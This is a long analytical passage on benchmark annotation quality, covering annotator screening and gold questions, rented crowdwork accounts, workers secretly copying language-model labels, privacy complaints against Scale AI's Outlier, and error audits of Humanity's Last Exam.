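The researchers recruited 350 people on Prolific and paid each of them $1 to take a screening test. The test was meant to show that candidates followed instructions carefully, understood the project's terms, could pick out the best action and the best justification for it, and could write suitable ones themselves. About 115 people (33%) passed, and 90 annotators did the main work. Payments to candidates came to $350, compared with about $1,240 for the 3,095 annotations that followed. The researchers give neither the pass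 mark nor the time the test took, so readers cannot tell how demanding it was or work out the hourly pay.

Rezaei and colleagues also checked the work of annotators who had passed screening. A question advanced only if two annotators agreed on the best action, and the researchers handled cases where annotators had written a new answer. This stage removed half of the questions. Experts then reviewed the rest and kept 85%. Some of these losses reflect faulty questions rather than careless annotators, but approval from a single screened annotator would not have been enough.

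When the items call for judgement, a test like this also has the side effect of selecting people who share the researchers' ideas of what is polite, safe or cooperative, because candidates passed partly by choosing the actions that the researchers considered best. These people are likely to agree with each other more than the general public would. In the earlier notation for judgement items, $r(i, G)$, the test has narrowed the population $G$.

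### The arithmetic of a ten-question test

A pass rate of 33% sounds strict, but how much it shows depends on the test and on who took it. Suppose a test has ten questions and a pass mark of eight. This is an illustration, not EgoNormia's own test. If a candidate gets each question right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

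On a ten-question test, a candidate who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of scoring at least eight, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance.

If half of the candidates are of each kind, 38 weaker candidates pass for every 93 strong ones, so the weaker kind make up about 29% of those who pass. The test raises the group's average accuracy from 80% to $0.71 \times 90\% + 0.29 \times 70\%$, or about 84%, and the requester turns away 34% of the candidates.

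The table shows how other rules would change the result for the same mixed group.

| Rule | Stronger candidates who pass | Weaker candidates who pass | Weaker share of those who pass | Average accuracy after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 93% | 38% | 29% | 84% |
| 8 out of 10, with one retake | over 99% | 62% | 38% | 82% |
| 9 out of 10 | 74% | 15% | 17% | 87% |
| 40 out of 50 | 99% | 8% | 7% | 89% |

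Allowing one retake on fresh questions undoes almost half of the gain, because a second attempt helps the weaker candidates far more than the stronger ones, nearly all of whom passed the first time. A higher pass mark keeps out more of the weaker candidates but rejects a quarter of the stronger ones. The longer test does well on both counts but requires many more answers. To end up with 30 annotators, a requester would need to test about 46 people on the short test (460 answers) or about 56 on the long one (2,800 answers).

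Short tests stop more guessers when each question has more options. On a test of ten yes/no questions, someone who clicks at random has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. With four options per question, the chance falls to about 0.04%.

Who passes depends as much on the mix of candidates as on the test. If only one candidate in five is the stronger kind, weaker annotators make up 62% of those who pass. A low pass rate doesn't show that the test is working, either. If every candidate were right 68% of the time, 33% of them would pass the ten-question test, and those who passed would be no better than those who failed. Requesters can check for this by giving the people who pass a second set of test questions. Their scores will drop if they passed by luck.

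A majority vote can improve accuracy more than the screening test does. If three people drawn at random from the unscreened group label each item and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time, compared with 84% for one screened annotator. A majority of three screened annotators is right 93% of the time. Using three annotators triples the cost of labelling, and the gain would be smaller if they made the same mistakes.

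### Training and repeated selection

In one of the few randomised trials of screening methods, Nangia and colleagues assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing reading-comprehension questions. One group only wrote questions, and another also wrote the explanations mentioned earlier. The other two groups first took a tutorial of quizzes and practice questions, and the top 60% went on to three short rounds of writing. After each round the researchers sent feedback and kept the top 80%. Experts graded the questions in every round for one of these groups. For the other, they graded only the tutorial and the first round, and the best workers graded after that. About 20% of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round, in which each trained group wrote roughly 1,600 questions.

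The researchers wanted questions that people could answer and models could not, so they measured the gap between human and model accuracy in percentage points. Ten people answered a sample of about 470 questions from each group. The table gives the gaps for two models of the time, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on the whole sample and on the questions that everyone answered the same way. The costs include payments to workers during training.

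| Group | Cost per question | RoBERTa gap, whole sample | RoBERTa gap, unanimous questions | UnifiedQA gap, whole sample | UnifiedQA gap, unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | $1.75 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| No training, explanations required | $2.00 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Trained, graded mostly by other workers | $5.00 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained, graded by experts | $3.76 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

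On the unanimous questions, training with expert grading roughly doubled the gap for both models. Over the whole sample the effect was weaker, and there was no gain for UnifiedQA. This is partly because people disagreed more about the expert-graded group's questions, agreeing unanimously on 58% of them, compared with 71% of the untrained group's. Nangia and colleagues attribute the lower agreement mainly to difficulty, though they accept that some questions may be ambiguous. Both models are long out of date, so only the ranking of the methods has much chance of holding for current systems.

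The trial shows that the quality of the grading matters. When several people graded the same question, experts agreed with each other more than workers did (alpha of 0.65 versus 0.33). In the group graded mostly by workers, the questions became harder mainly between the first and second rounds, the only point at which experts had graded the writing and chosen who continued. Requiring explanations without any selection achieved little. The trial cannot separate the effects of training and selection, because the same workers received the lessons, feedback and bonuses and went through the repeated cuts. A requester who copied only the tutorial might therefore see much less improvement.

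The researchers estimate that each worker who reached the final round of the expert-graded group spent six to seven hours in training and earned about $120 for it. Experts spent an average of 30 minutes grading each worker, and counting that time raises the cost per question from $3.76 to $4.23.

### Gold questions during the work

Gold questions can catch an annotator who passes an initial test and then stops trying, if the annotator cannot tell them apart from the other questions. Nangia and colleagues used them with the people who answered the finished questions. These workers first had to answer at least three of five test questions correctly, and 60% of the 200 who tried passed. Gold questions then made up 10% of their work. Workers whose accuracy on them fell below 50% lost access, which happened to seven people, and those who did well on them received bonuses.

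A rule like this catches guessers but rarely anyone else. After about 100 items, a worker has seen about ten gold questions. Each question in this job had five possible answers, so a random guesser would score below half on ten gold questions about 97% of the time. A worker who was right 70% of the time would score that low only 5% of the time. Workers who label few items are hard to assess. The average EgoNormia annotator completed 34 annotations, which would have included three or four gold questions at a rate of 10%.

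### Screened workers compared with experts

Zhang and colleagues applied several filters in a row in their summary project. Their test asked workers to rate three summaries on six yes/no qualities, such as whether the grammar was correct and whether the article supported every statement. To pass, a worker had to notice the attention check and differ from the researchers' own ratings at most once. This standard is harsh, because even counting only the first two summaries, with 12 ratings, someone who matched the researchers 90% of the time would fail about a third of the time.

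Of the 200 workers, 26 passed the screening test. The researchers then gave them ten longer tasks to see who could keep going, and 12 finished. Eight of the 12 later completed 30 tasks comparing summaries, with an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.08 for the untested workers. Finding the 12 cost $514, or about $43 each. Letting everyone do the comparison and then discarding unreliable workers with a statistical model kept 19% of the workers and produced an alpha of 0.38.

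The filters still let through at least one careless worker. One of the 12 submitted most of the longer tasks in less time than it takes to read the article. Removing this worker's ratings raised the group's alpha on those tasks from 0.396 to 0.454.

Workers who passed a screening test that required almost perfect agreement with the researchers did not demonstrably match experts on the job itself. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the rank correlation between the workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the sample was too small to tell whether the workers were good or bad. One possible explanation for the low correlation is that the test asked yes/no questions about the qualities of one summary, while the job was to score how much two summaries overlapped.

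In a larger and more recent comparison, Deng and colleagues required workers to pass the English test and to have an approval rate of at least 90% and at least 500 past tasks. They also hid attention checks among 5–10% of the questions and rejected the work of anyone who failed them. They write that this ensured high-quality annotations. Three workers judged each case, and the researchers compared the majority vote with expert labels from three graduate students who had settled their differences by discussion. The majority matched the experts 86.8% of the time on whether a summary contained a given fact, and 67.8% of the time on whether the book supported a sentence in the summary. If the workers' mistakes on the second question were independent, each worker would have been right about 62% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the experts 98.1% of the time on the first question and 91.6% on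 the second.

There was no group of unscreened workers for comparison, so nobody can say how much the filters improved the labels. The approval threshold was also well below the 99% at which Kummerfeld found better work. But attention checks can only show whether workers are paying attention, and these workers probably failed because checking a sentence against several pages of a novel is difficult.

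### What the thresholds cost workers

Past-task thresholds require people to do a lot of other work before they qualify, which Kummerfeld calls qualification labour. Requesters seldom publish their thresholds, so Kummerfeld looked at forums, blogs, course materials and Amazon's advice, and found that 5,000 or more approved tasks was a common requirement. Experienced workers advise newcomers to focus on reaching these milestones before they worry about money.

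Workers posting on Reddit reported taking between a month and a year to reach 5,000 tasks, with a median of 2.25 months. The paper's abstract describes this as full-time effort, but the calculation in the text assumes 20 hours a week, which comes to almost 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. At $2.54 an hour, the median Mechanical Turk wage in an earlier study by Hara and colleagues, a worker would earn about $500 in 200 hours. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, they would earn $1,450. One worker reported earning over $1,100 in the month it took. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of posts by people who reached 5,000 tasks and chose to write about it, and it leaves out those who gave up.

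There is a reasonable case for keeping the thresholds. Approval rates of 99% and above were associated with better work in Kummerfeld's experiment, and workers excluded by a threshold at least don't waste half an hour on a test. Some workers also support high thresholds. In one online discussion, a worker advised a requester to set the limit at 5,000. However, experienced workers benefit from a high limit because it reduces competition for the better-paid tasks.

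The case for requiring a minimum number of past tasks is weaker than the case for a minimum approval rate. Kummerfeld concludes that requesters who want a task minimum could set it at 2,500 without much loss of quality, and that a lower one might be enough for some jobs. But requesters who drop the task minimum may rely more on approval rates, which unfair rejections can lower.

Kummerfeld sets out several ways to manage with a lower limit or none:

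- Screening questions at the start of the task are simple to add, but workers who fail them usually go unpaid.
- Requesters can repair the data afterwards by collecting more labels per item or dropping the weakest workers, and then they bear the cost themselves.
- A short paid task, open to almost anyone, can identify the people to invite to the main job. This is the method Kummerfeld recommends most, combined with a low limit on past tasks.

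EgoNormia's $1 test is close to the third method, and it cost about $3 for each person who passed. A paid test still burdens workers if the pay is low. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for a test that took about half an hour, or about $2 an hour, and 174 of the 200 workers earned nothing more from the project.

### Official standards

A recommended national standard in China calls for annotators to pass a test. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers the labelling of training data for generative AI, not of benchmarks. Organisations that follow it must train and test their annotators, allow only those who pass to work, and keep records. They must repeat the training and the test at regular intervals and whenever the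 labelling rules change substantially, and suspend or remove people who fail.

The test has to cover relevant laws, understanding of labelling rules, use of labelling tools, recognition of security risks, and data security. The standard sets no pass mark, number of questions or interval between tests, and it does not require knowledge of the data's subject. An organisation could therefore comply with a ten-question test that most of its weaker annotators would pass on the second attempt. An assessor checks the training materials and test records, including whether everyone at work has a record of passing. The final version lists relevant laws first among the things to test, although the preceding draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), did not include them.

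*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a broader standard on the safety of generative AI services that contains the same testing requirements. Both standards forbid the same person from labeling and reviewing data in one task, a safeguard that benchmark developers could easily adopt.

The official summary of the international standard ISO/IEC 5259-4, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), describes common organisational approaches to data quality for both training and evaluation. However, the labelling guidance it lists concerns training data, and the summary does not mention testing the labellers.

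## Checking that the qualified person did the work

A screening test shows that somebody answered the sample items well, but not who that person was or who answered the later items. A paper that reports "verified annotators" may mean that someone checked the annotators' identity, their degrees and licences, or whether they did the work themselves. Checking one of these may not establish the others. For example, a pharmacist whose name and licence have been checked can still paste every item into a chatbot, and a mathematician can solve every item by hand while using someone else's account.

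### Identity

Platforms usually verify identity with a government document and a phone number, and some also photograph the worker's face. Scale AI, which helped create *Humanity's Last Exam*, also runs Outlier, a website where freelancers write prompts and rate language models' answers. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy*, the company and its service providers may collect selfies, images of government ID, and video or audio recordings when people sign up and "at regular intervals thereafter". They may use these to measure workers' faces or check their skills.

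Workers can get around such checks by using somebody else's account. Outlier bases its pay on what is customary in each country, so a Canadian account earns more than a Kenyan one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover among the people who trade these accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. The accounts on offer came from Outlier and several other services, including Prolific, where EgoNormia and ExpertQA recruited their annotators. Buyers hide their location with a residential proxy, which routes their connection through an ordinary household's internet address. Platforms can spot commercial VPNs because their addresses are well known, but a residential proxy is much harder to distinguish from someone connecting from home.

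The reporters posed as a resident of Spain and let a stranger with a Kenyan number open an Outlier account in that name. Outlier's text message reached the Spanish phone, and the site then asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they did not establish whether the account would have passed. They also paid a seller $100 for an account and received nothing, which suggests some of the accounts for sale don't exist. They found the best evidence that people work through other people's accounts when they posed as an account owner who wanted someone to do the work for 40% of the pay. One person who replied showed them a Canadian account and said its owner paid 50%. Another sent images with dates, project names and the proxy's Italian address. A third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts.

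In a rental like this, the ID is genuine and the account owner can pass a face check. Repeated face checks are a problem for someone who has bought an account outright, but an owner who takes half the pay has good reason to complete them whenever the platform asks. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. It did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks.

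How much a borrowed account harms a benchmark depends on the item. A capable mathematician in Nairobi can check an integral as well as the Canadian whose name is on the account. But if the developer wants to know how Canadians react to a joke, the label comes from someone outside the population the developer is studying. Borrowed accounts also undermine agreement statistics, which assume that the labels come from separate people. Relatives sometimes share one account, and a team may run dozens, so when three accounts agree on an item, one person may have answered it three times.

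### Credentials

Evidence for a credential can range from a line on a form (*Humanity's Last Exam*) to a background check (GDPval) to an outside body's records.

A background check may not cover credentials. Under the July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), workers supplied their own education and experience details when they registered. The policy gave examples of what a screening vendor might pass on after an identity or background check: name, date of birth, address, government ID, phone number, email address and picture. None of these shows that a person holds a degree. Outlier could also share workers' information with clients to show that it had confirmed their identity, but a benchmark developer would learn nothing about their competence from that confirmation.

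Where a public register exists, it is better evidence. Anyone can look up a British doctor on the General Medical Council's register and see whether they hold a licence to practise. But an impostor can copy a name and number from the register, so a licence check is only as reliable as the identity check that goes with it. Many occupations, including copyediting and software engineering, have no register. A university email address shows an affiliation but not a field or degree.

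An interview comes closer to testing what someone knows, and the interviewer can ask a physicist which part of physics they work on. But it fails if the candidate reads answers off a second screen or later passes the account to someone else.

### Work handed to a language model

Renting an account means splitting the pay with another person, while using a language model costs a worker little or nothing. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how many workers use one. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on models to produce text. In 2025, another team found that 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used models on open-ended questions. The second figure may be too low, because some participants may have feared losing pay if they admitted it. Both figures concern writing,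 so they don't show how often workers ask a model which label to choose. When a worker copies a label from a model, there is also no prose to inspect.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, recruiting them through social media, mailing lists, personal contacts and emails to people who had published on crowdsourcing. Most respondents worked in the engineering sciences, which included natural language processing, and more than half worked in Europe. One hundred had run crowdsourcing studies that collected free-text answers, and 44 of these 100 had noticed answers that came from a model.

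This 44% is the share of researchers who noticed model use, not the share of workers who used a model. It may be too high as an estimate for the whole field, since people who had met the problem were more likely to answer a survey about it. It may also be too low, since researchers can easily miss the signs. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed model use. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

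The table shows how the 44 researchers recognised it. The last column gives other things that could produce the same sign.

| Sign | Researchers, out of 44 | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 28 | Formal training in written English |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 | Long practice, or careless guessing |
| Very fluent or generic answers | 19 | A skilled writer, or a question that invites generic answers |
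| Close similarity between different workers' answers | 14 | An obvious answer, a shared web page, or one person with several accounts |
| Markup formatting | 14 | A draft written in a notes program |
| Resemblance to known model output | 13 | Stock phrases |
| The worker's own disclosure | 9 | – |
| A detection tool | 5 | An error by the tool |

Only a worker's own disclosure comes close to proving that they used a language model. Velutharambath and colleagues consider unusual speed a sound reason to exclude an answer, whatever the cause, because it indicates low effort. That is fair when someone answers faster than they could have read the item, but less so when they are only faster than other workers. The researchers also point out that detection tools do much worse on text that has been paraphrased or that differs from the tools' training data. They conclude that requesters cannot yet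 reliably tell authentic free-text answers from model-assisted ones.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected some workers to use models, and 31 of those took precautions. Of the 31, 21 warned workers not to use models, 19 added attention checks, ten disabled copying and pasting, and six added CAPTCHAs. The other ten did nothing, and half of them were unsure what to do. (The paper's abstract can leave the impression that half of all who foresaw the problem were at a loss, but the figure refers to these ten people.)

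Workers can get around all of these precautions without much difficulty. A warning against using language models may give them the idea. If they cannot copy a question, they can photograph it. Attention checks are designed to catch people who skim, but a language model processes every word of the instructions. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 PNAS study by Westwood as evidence that model-written answers can pass standard quality checks and that AI agents can complete whole surveys without a person. The screening methods in the previous section were built to catch inattentive or unskilled people, and a worker who consults a good model does not appear to be either.

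Requesters can make using a model less convenient. Velutharambath and colleagues mention restricting a study to phones, where switching between programs is more awkward, and using Prolific's optional authenticity checks on free-text questions. One respondent preferred a small in-house group with random checks on its answers. Supervised work is probably the only dependable option for very important items, but it gives up most of the speed and low cost of crowdsourcing.

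When they suspected that workers had used a model, 25 of the 44 researchers excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and six kept them without any special treatment. Some did more than one of these. Seventeen researchers rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. Seven reported workers to the platform, seven withheld payment and seven confronted workers. Thirteen took no action against workers.

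### What copied labels do to a benchmark

Suppose three annotators answer each yes/no item in a benchmark, and the majority's answer becomes the reference answer. Yes and no are equally common. Each annotator and a language model, X, are right 90% of the time, so copying X doesn't change an annotator's accuracy. A rival model, Y, is right 95% of the time. All mistakes are independent, except that annotators who copy X also copy its mistakes. The table shows how the benchmark changes with the share of annotators who copy X.

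| Annotators who copy X | Wrong reference answers | Kappa between annotators | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.64 | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| One in three | 4.7% | 0.68 | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| All | 10.0% | 1.00 | 100.0% | 86.0% |

When nobody copies, the reference answer is wrong only if at least two annotators slip on the same item, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

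When two or more of the three annotators copy X's answer, it becomes the reference answer by majority vote, whether or not it is correct. If a third of all annotators copy, this happens on about 26% of items. A single copier's vote also decides every item on which the other two disagree.

At a copying rate of one in three, close to the rates that Velutharambath and colleagues cite for writing tasks, X overtakes Y even though Y is the better model. Fewer than 5% of the reference answers are wrong, which would be respectable for many published benchmarks. Kappa, the usual measure of quality, rises from 0.64 to 0.68 even though the benchmark has become worse. Gold questions would not reveal the copying either, since each annotator is still right 90% of the time. In the earlier formula for pooled ratings, copying turns the annotators' individual noise into bias that they share.

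The example assumes that every annotator copies the same model and gets the same answer from it. If annotators used several models with unrelated mistakes, the damage would be smaller. If the models tended to make the same mistakes, every model that resembled X would gain a little and the others would lose.

Workers who secretly use a model can spoil a benchmark even when the model labels better than they do. GPT-4o matched the experts far more often than HAMLET's crowdworkers did, so workers who had secretly used it would have produced much better labels. But those labels would have been useless for testing GPT-4o, which would have scored close to 100% because its answers were being compared with its own labels.

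Judgement items suffer in a different way, because the reference answer is supposed to record how a population responds. If a share $c$ of annotators copy a model, the recorded share becomes

$$r'(i) = (1 - c)\, r(i, G) + c\, m(i)$$

where $m(i)$ is 1 if the model applies the label to item $i$ and 0 if it does not. Take a comment that 55% of the population finds offensive. If a third of the annotators copy a model that considers it harmless, the recorded share falls to about 37% and the majority label flips. Researchers in the survey worried about this loss of variety. Of the 127 who described the effects of model-written answers, 24 said that such answers were more alike and 16 that they reflected fewer perspectives.

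A human baseline is also easy to contaminate. If biologists consult a model while they take a test, their scores partly measure the model's ability. *ABC-Bench* had its biologists' screens captured while they worked, which provides evidence that could reveal such use.

People who write items can also copy answers from models, though the difficulty filter in *Humanity's Last Exam* happens to block some of this copying. If a contributor copied a reference answer from one of the models the software consulted, that model would probably give the same answer again, and the filter would reject an exact-answer question as too easy. A wrong answer copied from a model the software didn't consult would pass the filter.

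### When model help is harmless

Only 14 of the 120 researchers who gave a view on when model use is acceptable said it never is. Sixty-one accepted it in some circumstances, most often for editing and grammar (22 people). Ten of the 61 accepted it for factual tasks. Another 40 accepted it in studies of language models themselves or of how people work with them.

Help from a model does not harm a benchmark if the model has no influence on which answer counts as correct, or if the annotator confirms the answer independently. A chemist whose first language is Korean can ask a model to tidy the English of a question. The chemist should reread the result because, according to work that Velutharambath and colleagues cite, models can alter the meaning of a text even in light edits. An annotator can use a model to find the regulation that settles a legal question if they then read the regulation.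 A database specialist can let a model draft a query if they check it by hand against the tables.

When developers openly use a model to draft items, as in EgoNormia, they can plan for it, unlike when annotators use one secretly. The weak point is the human checking that follows, because people may approve a plausible draft without examining it closely, especially if they have three minutes per item rather than an hour. Where the reference answer depends on judgement, it is safer to collect the annotator's own answer before showing them the model's.

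Velutharambath and colleagues advise requesters who allow some tool use to give examples of what is and isn't permitted, and to ask workers which tool they used, for what, and how much they relied on it. Workers are more likely to answer truthfully if the answer doesn't affect their pay. Requesters can then compare labels made with and without help, which they can't do if every worker has a reason to hide their tool use.

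### False accusations and unpaid time

A requester who judges answers by their style will accuse some honest people. The experiment on AI-written articles by Russell and colleagues gives some idea of how many. Suppose workers submit 1,000 answers and 340 come from a language model, matching the 34% who admitted to using one on Prolific. In the experiment, frequent users of language models caught 93% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human-written ones. Judges with the same accuracy would flag 316 of the copied answers and 20 honest ones, so about 6% of their accusations would be false. The inexperienced group caught 57% and wrongly flagged 52%. Judges with that accuracy would flag 194 copied answers and 343 honest ones, so nearly two in three of their accusations would be false.

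Skilled judges' accusations are also less reliable when cheating is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers came from a model, the better group would flag about 47 of those and 29 honest ones, so 38% of the accusations would be false. The real figures may well be worse, since Russell and colleagues tested judges on whole articles and a crowdworker's answer may be two sentences long.

Rejections can keep an honest worker from getting later jobs. Someone with 300 approved tasks and no rejections drops below a 99% approval rate after four rejections, and many requesters set their minimum around there. It therefore seems better to exclude a suspect answer from the data but still pay for it, unless the evidence is much stronger than writing style. Excluding answers can also distort the data, and Velutharambath and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without the suspect ones.

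Checks such as interviews, document uploads and repeated face scans also take time that workers may not be paid for. Outlier workers from Portugal, the United States, the United Kingdom, Argentina and Germany told reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that their hours in training and meetings were mostly unpaid. Tight deadlines probably lead some workers to use models. According to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), by the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, Outlier workers reported time limits of around twenty minutes per task and half pay if they ran over. Two researchers in the survey thought that workers use models less when the pay is fair, the task is meaningful and the time allowed is realistic. This is only an opinion, but requesters can act on it without taking workers' photographs.

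### Privacy and the complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data-protection regulators, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers to undergo biometric verification to earn money. It puts the number of Outlier freelancers at more than 900,000, a figure that Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) repeated the same day. Outlier's freelancers mostly work on training rather than benchmarks, but a benchmark developer who hires verified experts through a vendor may be paying for the same kinds of check.

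The complaints rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, and each concerns an individual worker. As Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains, they went to several countries because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, and without one no single regulator takes the lead. They make three allegations:

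- Advertising and analytics tools tracked people while they worked and passed details about them to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- Workers had to go through repeated biometric identity checks, which the verification firm Persona carried out.
- Scale AI did not answer workers who asked for copies of their own data.

The most specific evidence comes from recordings of network traffic. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), one worker's recording from May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with Fullstory, LinkedIn, Google and others. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Sources differ on the number of trackers. IrpiMedia cites 16, from a report by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works that also drew on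 35 interviews. Reuters found as many as 19 in the filings it reviewed.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses such tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay contributors accurately. A spokesperson said that a separate tool records time and screen activity on some projects, and that contributors opt into it and switch it on themselves. The regulators had not ruled when these reports appeared.

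Scale AI's reasons fit some tools much better than others. Face checks address the trade in rented accounts, even if they do not stop it. A keystroke log could show whether a worker typed an answer or pasted it. It is hard to see how a TikTok advertising tracker would help establish who did the work, so a regulator could accept the identity checks and still object to the trackers.

Consent is also disputed. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when refusing means losing paid work. A company can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it must then show that the processing is necessary and that workers' rights do not outweigh its interests. Face measurements that identify a person are subject to stricter rules, which usually require explicit consent. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an article in the Yale Law Journal, describes how the EU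 added to these protections in 2024 with the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

The same law applies to small research teams as well as large platforms. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written answers in a professional exam, and the examiner's comments on them, are personal data. By the same reasoning, an annotator's answers to a screening test and a spreadsheet note reading "suspected ChatGPT" are probably personal data too. An annotator in the EU can ask for a copy, and the team normally has a month to reply. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more than they need. A benchmark developer who needs to know that an annotator is a licensed doctor can check the register, record the date and result, and delete any passport scan.

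## Errors in benchmarks that experts wrote or checked

Experts wrote or checked many of the hardest AI benchmarks, yet auditors have found a faulty question or a disputed reference answer in roughly 15% to 60% of their items, depending on the benchmark and on what counted as a fault. It is unclear whether the choice of people is to blame, because the experts often worked under rules that let bad items through, and no audit has compared them with other people doing the same job.

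### Humanity's Last Exam

Most contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and they came from more than 500 institutions. Anyone could submit a question that the leading models failed, in the hope of winning a prize or co-authorship. Between one and three reviewers then looked at each question for a few minutes. Under their instructions, reviewers did not need the knowledge to check an answer, and they could mark it "unsure" if it did not convince them.

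Phan and colleagues tried to measure the errors before release. Experts from leading American research universities reviewed 200 questions, and the people who wrote the disputed questions could reply. The organisers then searched the whole set for similar problems, using warning signs such as open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounded numbers, and question writers with a low acceptance rate. After removing or revising such questions, they audited a fresh 200. The experts still disputed 15.4% of these, with a margin of about five points either way. At that rate, they would dispute about 385 of the 2,500 public questions.

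In July 2025, FutureHouse, an outside research group that builds AI tools for science, reported a figure almost twice as high for chemistry and biology. It checked the 321 text-only questions in those subjects using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at 29%.

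Phan and colleagues replied with their own audit of the biology, chemistry and health questions. It put the error rate at about 18% after several reviewers had checked each question and its author had responded to them. The rate rose to 25% if a single reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as wrong, so much of the gap between the two audits comes from the counting rule. The organisers also argued that some questions rest on the contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm. That is a reasonable defence of answers the literature doesn't address, but FutureHouse's 30% were answers that the literature contradicted. Relying on a contributor's own experiments also means that the correctness of the question depends on one person's word.

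### All 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire public set in *HLE-Verified*. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen division develops language models. It recruited experts, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, through two outside suppliers. These experts judged the question, the reference answer and the written explanation separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the models' attempts alongside the earlier judgments. A question passed unchanged only if there was positive reason to think that both the question and the answer were sound. If a faulty question seemed repairable without changing what it tested, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs, and in-house experts decided the final version.

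The team judged 668 questions sound as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The revised and unresolved questions make up about three-quarters of the benchmark, but not all of them were wrong. Some revised questions had faults only in their explanations, which don't affect scores. Some unresolved questions came from subjects such as the humanities, where the team thought that nobody could settle the answer objectively.

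Zhai and colleagues do not say how many revisions changed only the explanation, but their scores allow an estimate. They tested seven models before and after revision, both on all the text-only questions and on only those whose wording or answer had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 percentage points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the full text-only set. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of that set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About 86% of the benchmark is text-only, so 26% of the text-only set would be about 560 questions. On this estimate, somewhat more than half of the revisions changed the question or the answer, and the rest changed only the explanation.

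Some of these changes were small. In computer science, 95% of the faults in the questions were in notation or formatting. The faults in the answers were more serious, because most of the faulty answers were incorrect, including 89% of those in mathematics and 97% of those in biology and medicine.

Other revisions are debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. One question is what acceptance rate a tester should expect if the same model does both. The contributor's answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips do the arithmetic a little differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm but may not be what a tester would see on real hardware.

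### What wrong answers do to a score

Suppose that a share $e$ of the reference answers are wrong. A model is right on a share $a$ of the sound items, and on the others it happens to give the same wrong answer as the benchmark with probability $m$. Its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

If 20% of the reference answers are wrong and a model matches a wrong one 5% of the time, a model that is right on 90% of the items with correct reference answers scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 73\%$. A model that is right on 80% of those items scores 65%, so the measured gap is eight points instead of ten. A model that is right on all of them scores only 81%.

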